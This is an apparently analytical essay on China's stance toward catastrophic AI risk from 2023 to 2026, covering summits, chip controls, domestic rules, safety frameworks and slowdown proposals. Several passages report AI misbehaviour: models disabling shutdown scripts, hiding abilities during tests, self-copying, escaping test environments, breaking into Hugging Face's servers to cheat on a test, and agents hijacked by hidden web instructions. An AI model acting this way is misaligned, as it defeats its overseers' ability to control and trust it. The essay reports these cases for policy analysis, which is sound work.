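The most specific agreement came at the leaders' next meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently. Zeng Yi had asked the Security Council for much the same nuclear rule sixteen months earlier.

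The United States, Britain and France had committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. By agreeing, China gave Washington something it wanted. The concession was probably small, because no Chinese leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and the two presidents announced no way of checking compliance. Still, the understanding was more concrete than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, because it named one decision that people must not hand over to AI.

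The United States did not ease its chip restrictions on China in return. Biden repeated his position on technology restrictions in almost the same words as a year before. On 2 December, about two weeks after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the high-speed memory used in AI chips. It also added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

### Chips after 2024

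The controls eased in one respect a year later, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is better than the chips that Washington had restricted in 2022, but by the time of Trump's decision, in December 2025, Nvidia had a newer generation, which China still could not buy. The decision had little to do with safety, and China's record at AI summits played no visible part in it.

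When talks on AI resumed in 2026, the US explicitly excluded chip controls. Trump and Xi had agreed in May on a new government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At preparatory talks in New York that September, the US proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chip-making tools were not part of the discussion. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) described these controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

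China went ahead without them. Days later the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so China did not get the international framework it had asked for in Geneva either.

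In October 2023 and again in November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls just before a meeting on AI or with Xi, and both times China took part and agreed to something. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers now have to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang 2026). In Shenzhen, by the American account, Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The chip disputes remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng 2026).

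If China was offering cooperation on safety in exchange for chips, it got little in return and kept offering anyway. This weakens the simplest tactical explanation but doesn't rule it out, because chips may have mattered less to Beijing by 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the Chinese were probably "many years behind". Bessent had an interest in making the controls look firm and China look behind. Access and reputation are more plausible explanations, since China received both whether or not Washington made concessions on chips.

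### Why a cheap promise does not prove bad faith

The main objection to the tactical reading is that a government that truly feared a catastrophe would also have signed. It would have wanted the scientific report, the contact with other governments and the public statement that the danger existed. Signing the Declaration committed Britain and Canada to just as little, and few people took their acceptance as a sign of insincerity.

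Scholars of international relations and economics use the idea of a costly signal for this problem, meaning an action that someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to take because they would lose too much by it. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking the West for matching cuts. Western governments had learned little from decades of Soviet talk about peace, since a leader planning an attack would have said the same things. The cuts were better evidence of Soviet intentions because such a leader would have kept the tanks.

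A signal that is easy to send reveals little about a government's sincerity, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to be sincere or purely tactical, and that a sincere government would sign the Declaration 95 times out of 100 and a tactical one 90 times. After China signs, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. Now suppose China holds back its best model for several months to test it, which a sincere government might do 40 times out of 100 and a tactical one only 5. That alone would raise the chance from 50% to 40/(40 + 5), or about 89%.

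China's signature would be evidence of bad faith only if a tactical government were more likely to sign than a sincere one. That seems unlikely at Bletchley, where both had good reasons to sign. Truss could fairly say that the signature was no reason to trust China, but it also didn't add to the case for distrust.

In November 2023 China made no sacrifice that would have signaled its sincerity, but this is also weak evidence, because no published account shows anyone at the summit asking China for one.

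## Did China act at home as if it took catastrophic risk seriously?

China acted only partly as if it took catastrophic risk seriously, though much more so by 2026 than in 2023. When it accepted the Bletchley Declaration, its own AI rules dealt mainly with forbidden content, discrimination and data. By September 2026, a standards committee under the internet regulator was warning of models that refuse to shut down and AI agents that start cyberattacks on their own. But the committee issued that warning as guidance. The rules companies had to obey were still mostly about content, and no known Chinese rule required developers to test a model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it.

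Domestic measures are the main test of sincerity, since signing at Bletchley had cost almost nothing.

### The rules of 2023

China began regulating AI early, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. Singer and colleagues describe the immediate priority as "content security", which meant protecting the Party's control of information. The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 had the same focus and required providers to assess their services, mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive content.

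Beijing relaxed its main AI rules between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July because the leadership wanted economic growth after the COVID lockdowns. The final version gave development and safety equal weight. During those months, the extinction statement appeared and China's UN ambassador spoke of risks beyond human control. If the Western warnings had frightened the leadership, the text would probably have become stricter, or at least gained a clause on dangerous abilities.

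The rules also leave large gaps. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the country's regulation focuses on companies that offer AI services and exempts research and open-source release. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model, or let anyone download it, and stay largely outside the rules.

On 11 October 2023, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, issued a draft standard for the security reviews companies needed to register a service. Concordia AI counted 31 risks in the draft, in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular types of service. Companies would inspect 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had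 to be acceptable. They would also put 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to pass.

A model could therefore fail 100 questions and still pass the test. That margin might be tolerable for biased or offensive answers, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a nerve agent. The draft did not address loss of control. TC260's final document of February 2024 told companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves. But Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, pointed out that it set no concrete tests for these dangers, and that the May 2024 first draft of a national standard based on it left them out.

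The ethics review procedure came closer to the Western concerns. The science ministry and nine other departments completed it in October 2023, and it took effect on 1 December. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up a review committee of at least seven people. For some kinds of work, the authorities also had to arrange an independent expert review before development began. This work included highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health, a category that could cover much of advanced AI. Concordia AI noted that Chinese rules rarely apply at the research stage, and thought the procedure's importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

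Concordia AI found in 2023 that China had strong regulatory tools but was not using them against the dangers of frontier AI. Companies already had to assess their own models before entering them in a government registry. Ng, who works at Concordia, said that if officials became worried about biological weapons, they could add that subject to the assessment without passing a new law. Because adding such a test would have taken little legal effort, its absence is stronger evidence that China was not acting as if it took catastrophic risk seriously.

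### The Party's call for oversight

The Party gave AI safety higher priority in July 2024, when its Third Plenum called for a system to supervise and regulate it. The Third Plenum is a meeting at which the Party's leadership sets economic and social policy for about five years. The decision listed this goal alongside other public safety matters, such as pandemics and cybersecurity. It did not specify which risks the system should address, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

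Party study materials that Xi helped to edit went further, Ng reported, urging officials to prevent risks in advance and minimise them. They also referred favourably to the international safety summits and the European Union's AI law. Ng called the plenum's decision one of the strongest public signals so far that top leaders cared about AI safety. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) agreed that the subject had become a higher priority for Beijing, but thought it was still tied to geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology.

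In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that regulation might follow.

The first measure to follow was a set of emergency guidelines, which TC260 published that September. They sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and set out how companies should prepare, when to suspend a service and when to inform regulators. Concordia AI saw them as a response to Xi's request. But the guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, mention AI-assisted hacking only briefly and leave out loss of control. Officials turning Xi's general phrase into a procedure therefore started with the dangers they already knew.

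### Three safety frameworks

The best evidence that officials were thinking about catastrophe is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260 wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the document's introduction.

That version contained China's first explicit official scenario of a future loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee said it could not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Chinese leaders had said in 2023 that people must stay in control of AI, and ten months after Bletchley a government committee was describing how they might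 lose it.

The 2025 version added a sudden leap in machine intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. It recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it also covered weapons much more fully. The drafters feared that extremists could use AI to learn about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep such sensitive material out of their training data. They also acknowledged for the first time that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They proposed better assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models, which was a weak response to the problem they had described.

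The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It warns that anyone can now order a complex cyberattack in ordinary language, and that an agent with a legitimate goal might decide on an attack by itself and cause widespread damage without warning. These passages are as specific as most Western writing on the subject.

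Yet the same document calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Its list of safety risks includes other countries using export controls to cut off chips and software, which fits the double meaning of *anquan* but is unrelated to machines escaping control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautioned that the Party's political goals remain central to its idea of AI safety, and that parts of that idea are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a reason not to count every mention of safety as agreement with the Western warnings, but the passages on shutdown and self-copying are hard to read as being about censorship.

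On balance, TC260's frameworks seem to be mostly for Chinese readers, as Sheehan and Singer concluded about the 2025 version. That makes them better evidence of domestic concern than anything Chinese diplomats said in 2023, whereas they would be weak evidence if they were mainly for foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration released the 2025 version during its own cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to new domestic standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. But TC260 also publishes the frameworks in English, and according to Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited the third version the day after it appeared, when a reporter asked about American calls to slow down.

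### What is binding, advisory or only said

| Status | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Rules on algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI services (2023) | Mainly content, data and social stability |
| Binding | Ethics review (from December 2023) | Research in sensitive fields, including some highly autonomous systems |
| Binding | Revised Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | A general promise of better risk monitoring, with no new duties for AI developers |
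| Advisory | AI Safety Governance Frameworks (2024, 2025, 2026) | Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, among many other risks |
| Advisory | Emergency guidelines (September 2025) | Incidents involving content, data and attacks on AI systems |
| Advisory | Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, including "operational loss of control" |
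| Voluntary | Company safety commitments | Testing and risk management |
| Only said | Third Plenum (July 2024), Politburo session (April 2025), Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) | Oversight, risk warning and human control |

The table's clearest warnings about catastrophe are in its advisory and spoken parts. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. The state can clearly limit AI products when it wants to, as it did in one of the newer regulations, on emotional companionship, which is the subject of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

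Advisory guidance can have more force in China than elsewhere. In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, said that the third framework was not mandatory but that regulators could judge companies against it. Sheehan and Singer also expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed for the first framework within four months. The standards in effect by October 2025 included some on labelling AI-generated content, an old concern of the censors, but none of those that Sheehan and Singer mention dealt with loss of control.

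AI agents may change this. When the agent software OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The guidelines on agents, which followed in May, call for developers to become better at stopping an agent that misbehaves and for users to have the final say over its decisions. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for agents. Most of this work deals with data leaks and unauthorised actions, but a reliable way to interrupt an agent would also help against a more dangerous one.

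Enforcement of safety measures is weaker than the texts suggest. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the technical centre of China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said the country urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, and for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). His comments suggest that, nearly three years after the Bletchley summit, China did not yet routinely check whether the safeguards worked.

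A comprehensive AI law could make some of the guidance compulsory. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law was no longer an urgent priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have explicit power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

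### What companies promised

In 2023, Chinese companies mostly published general principles of AI ethics, while leading American companies promised specific measures, such as hiring people to attack their own models. The difference in stated commitments then narrowed. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

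Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry. This is some evidence that the idea had support inside China, because the companies made these promises to a Chinese body. But a company can release a model without the alliance's approval.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post by a co-author of a paper with the same title, argues that Chinese companies have not taken the steps to manage risk that their American peers have. The writer wants Chinese companies to test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and to follow published safety policies. The writer also calls the American efforts insufficient.

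Safeguards can also make a model less useful to customers. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. A developer that makes its model worse at hacking may also make it worse at this sort of defence.

Open models are especially hard to keep safe. Concordia AI reported that in 2023 researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities got such models to stop refusing harmful requests using only 100 harmful examples and an hour on one processor. The models remained useful for other tasks. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, and the 2025 framework recommends this for knowledge about weapons. A Chinese model has also evaded controls itself, when Moonshot's Kimi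 K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research bodies under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, said it had government support. Several of the scientists behind it, among them Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, had signed the 2023 warnings.

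At its launch, the association called for early warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", but it had limited ability to act on this. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it did not seem to have staff, researchers or a budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The association's main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in its English name.

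Some of its members do test models. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when someone reduced their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to copy themselves without control. This was serious work on loss of control at a state-backed institution, but it gave no one the power to hold back a model that did badly.

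Singer and colleagues attribute the association's origin partly to Western influence. They argue that Chinese participation in the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth. They say the British and American institutes announced at Bletchley then gave Chinese scientists a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role over the following months.

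The evidence of Bletchley's influence is strong for the institution itself. The association described itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, and governments had no such institutes before Bletchley. Its launch document cited the summits and the foreign institutes. Without Bletchley, China might well have founded some other safety body, but probably not this one and not in Paris.

It is harder to show that the Western warnings made the subject legitimate inside the Chinese government. The Party's study materials mention the summits favourably, which supports the claim, since Xi and his colleagues would hardly have praised something they considered a foreign trick. But the 2021 ethics norms had already called for human control of AI, and the authorities had let Zeng Yi warn of extinction at the UN before the Bletchley summit. TC260 said its first framework implemented Xi's initiative,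 which also came before the summit. Officials may have preferred to credit their own leader for a foreign idea, but rapid progress in AI gave them enough reason to worry even without the Western warnings.

The extinction statement is the weakest part of this account, because it had very few Chinese signatories and Chinese officials rarely echoed its language. It may have helped Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin by showing that respected colleagues abroad shared their fears. Bletchley probably did more, because other governments were now holding meetings about frontier AI, which gave the Chinese government a practical reason to need experts on it. That fits Singer and colleagues' judgement that Beijing backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

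They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of the association's influence at home. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The government's action plan from the same conference contained detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. The association had gained a bigger platform but had not secured binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected China's planned world AI organisation to replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

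### How high a priority?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write AI standards and tests models, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. The report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over a human-level AI a medium-to-low priority, rating the possible harm as very high but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because CAICT considered them much more likely, though less harmful.

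This ranking is evidence that Chinese institutions did not treat loss of control as urgent, though CAICT did not dismiss the danger and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT's method gives so much weight to near-term likelihood that it tends to rank any unprecedented disaster low until the disaster is close. The report is also ten months older than the 2026 framework, so CAICT might rank the risk differently now.

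CAICT took cyberattacks more seriously. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got a working program in 32.7% of attempts. The models were already public, so the tests could warn users but not prevent the release. Companies also choose whether to take part in CAICT's evaluations, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT invites them to register. According to the report itself, foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws and values.

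Research grew faster than regulation. Chinese groups published nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Some tested models for a tendency to seek power. But Corvino and Li wrote in August 2024 that the state had yet to make any major investment in safety research, for example through its natural science foundation. The growth in papers is therefore better evidence of scientists' concern than of the government's willingness to fund the work.

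Corvino and Li's 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities suggests that educated young people put little pressure on the government to do more about catastrophic AI risk. Only about one in six thought AI might eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% disagreed. The students ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

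American adults also put AI last when pollsters asked them a nearly identical question, so the low ranking is not peculiar to China. But when the students had to pick the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. And 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although that answer matched official policy. The survey covers two elite universities in one city and cannot show what the leadership believes. It suggests that these students would have accepted stricter safety rules, though few were worried enough to ask for rules against extinction.

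## Was China willing to slow down, as some of the warnings asked?

China has never agreed to slow down, but as of early December 2026 no government had offered it a mutual slowdown. In 2023 Beijing accepted that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe but did not endorse a pause. When the heads of American companies called for slower progress in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry attacked "fear-mongering", then a day later called for better safeguards against loss of control. These responses are weak evidence of how China would treat a deal that bound both sides, because the best-known of the American proposals also included tighter limits on China's chips.

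### The threat without the remedy

A securitizing move needs its audience to accept both the threat and the remedy, and in 2023 the Chinese government accepted only the threat. Neither the Politburo nor China's ambassador to the United Nations asked anyone to stop training more powerful models, and the Bletchley Declaration and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included no such request. China Daily's opinion piece in favour of the pause letter was the nearest thing to state support for a halt.

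Almost no government that took the warnings seriously in 2023 backed a pause. The other 27 countries at Bletchley accepted the same danger as China without promising to halt anything, and Britain, the host, was in no rush even to regulate. China's failure to back a pause is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Its stated reason for going no further is more distinctive.

### Development and security as equals

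Chinese officials say they give equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The phrase is in the 2023 generative AI rules, and the Foreign Ministry was still using it in September 2026.

An official who has to treat development and safety as equals cannot easily argue for a halt, which deliberately gives up some development for a time to gain some safety. The same official can argue for tests, monitoring and emergency switches, which let development continue. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes a halt even harder to defend, because a country that stops while its rival carries on becomes less secure, even if its machines become safer. Zhou Hongyi of 360 made that point in 2023.

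However, the formula is better read as a description of what the leadership currently prefers, and it does not legally prevent a slowdown. The Party has put other goals ahead of growth when it wanted to. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and within months it had destroyed most of an industry worth about $100 billion. If Xi decided that a certain kind of AI was too dangerous to build, officials would present a ban as consistent with the formula.

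### New calls in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 pause letter was a weak first test of China's willingness to slow down, because it set a limit above anything that Chinese companies could build. By 2026 a general slowdown would have held them back. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one that March.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The Chinese signers included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had both supported government power to halt dangerous development two years earlier. They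 accepted the threat and a stronger remedy than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. But they signed as individuals, and no Chinese official seems to have responded. The ban was also easier to support than a pause in one respect, since it applied to a technology nobody had yet built.

In late July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading American AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. A week earlier the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test. Hajdari thought Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down, and noted that Xi had just urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

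Hajdari also suggested that a country closing the gap so quickly would not normally agree to slow down. That is true of a country that expects to overtake its rival, but near-equality can make limits easier to accept, because neither side has to agree to stay far behind. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

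Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most prominent call to slow down in an essay on Saturday 12 September, which asked AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same essay Amodei urged Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the tools for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei also described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

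A Chinese reader therefore saw one proposal for the Americans to slow down by choice and another for China to slow down because it could not get the hardware.

### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and were in nobody's interest. He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development instead. Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), uses this wording and presents the remarks as a response to company heads who wanted to slow the technology down. Anyone who read only that report would conclude that China had dismissed the safety worries as scaremongering.

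In Chinese the remark is more ambiguous. Guo spoke of people who spread "all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), without saying whether the supposed threat was AI or China. Xinhua's fuller Chinese report includes the question he was answering, in which the reporter mentioned the call for a slowdown and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. Guo could have been rejecting either idea, or both. A headline writer at Xinhua decided that he meant narratives about AI as a threat. His complaint about confrontation and competition better fits narratives about China as a threat, since fear of AI itself would not start a confrontation.

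Guo's answer the next day also supports the second reading. This time he was asked about the slowdown and how China assessed the risks of AI. According to Xinhua, he replied that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", it was all the more important to regulate it well and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China took the risks seriously and gave development and security equal emphasis, and he pointed to the safety framework that a standards committee had released the day before. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

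Guo probably did not mean on Monday that the danger from AI was invented, since on Tuesday he asked for safeguards against it. He accepted the threat and treated the speed of AI as a reason for better safeguards, but over the two days he never discussed whether AI should slow down.

Others in Beijing were harsher. China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", although, as Stan pointed out, it was a chief executive's personal blog post, not White House policy. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The industry commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei admitted a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen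 the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

In March 2023 the same newspaper had reported Chinese objections to the pause letter without accusing anyone of trying to hold China back, an accusation that Chinese commentators mostly did not make that year. The simpler explanation for the change is that the proposals were different, though the Chinese press may also have become more suspicious after three more years of chip controls. The pause letter named no country, whereas Amodei's essay named China as a danger and asked for measures against it, so the accusation fairly described part of the essay.

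Some Chinese critics even took the danger from AI for granted. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times report, Chen (2026) argued that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks disappear. In *不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), the nationalist Chinese news site 观察者网 summarized a Guardian report and mocked American executives for worrying more about China's rise than about whether AI might destroy humanity. According to the summary, Amodei thought the United States could slow down only to a point that left China no room to catch up. Anthropic had spent millions of dollars lobbying for safety rules, but would oppose any policy that it thought gave China a chance to overtake the United States.

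These arguments help China, so Chinese media had an obvious interest in printing them. Even so, they explain the official reaction better than disbelief in the danger does. A government that feared AI as much as Amodei did could have objected to the essay for the same reasons.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi arrived in Washington nine days after Guo's first answer. On 24 September he told President Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also wanted them to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of his remarks does not mention a slowdown.

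The summit's results don't include a slowdown either. On AI, the summit produced the regular dialogue, with its next round due by November, and the channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence.

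CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from getting worse. Such a channel does not by itself restrain either government, but it could be useful in a slowdown, since governments that report accidents to each other learn something about what the other side is building.

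The Americans had similar aims for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that he hoped to build the notification channel with China and compare standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi again asked in Shenzhen for coordination against AI's security risks. But Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

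### The case that China is open to an agreement

On 13 October 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, updated its memo of promising Chinese statements. MIRI argues that China has shown since at least 2017 that it is willing to take part in governing AI worldwide, and that its government and leading experts want to coordinate with other countries.

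The quotations are real, and several come from top Chinese officials, but the speakers did not necessarily see slowing down as the remedy.

| Speaker | Role | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | President and Party leader | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a global framework |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Premier | A global framework "as soon as possible" |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Vice-premier | "Robust rules", discussed under the United Nations |
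| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Ambassador to the United Nations | Testing, and the ability to stop a system |
| TC260, September 2026 | Standards committee | Vigilance about AI that improves itself |
| Xiao Qian, April 2025 | Scholar at Tsinghua | Trust and cooperation between China and the United States |
| Zeng Yi, March 2023 | Scientist at a state academy | A pause of at least six months |

Only Zeng Yi backed a pause, by signing the 2023 letter as a scientist. None of the officials in the memo proposed stopping or slowing AI development.

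Ding came closest to calling for a slowdown. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would, if it continued, lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and he was criticising the race itself, not just the accidents it might cause. But he may have been criticising American conduct as much as the pace of research, and he asked for rules without saying whether they should slow anyone down.

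The scholars in the memo are more worried than the officials and have less power. At a discussion with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng Yi said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. Xue Lan, the government adviser, complained there that the existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xiao Qian wanted China and the United States to rebuild trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI", but Global Times also quoted her among Amodei's critics in September 2026. Wanting an agreement with the Americans is compatible with disliking an American plan to restrict China.

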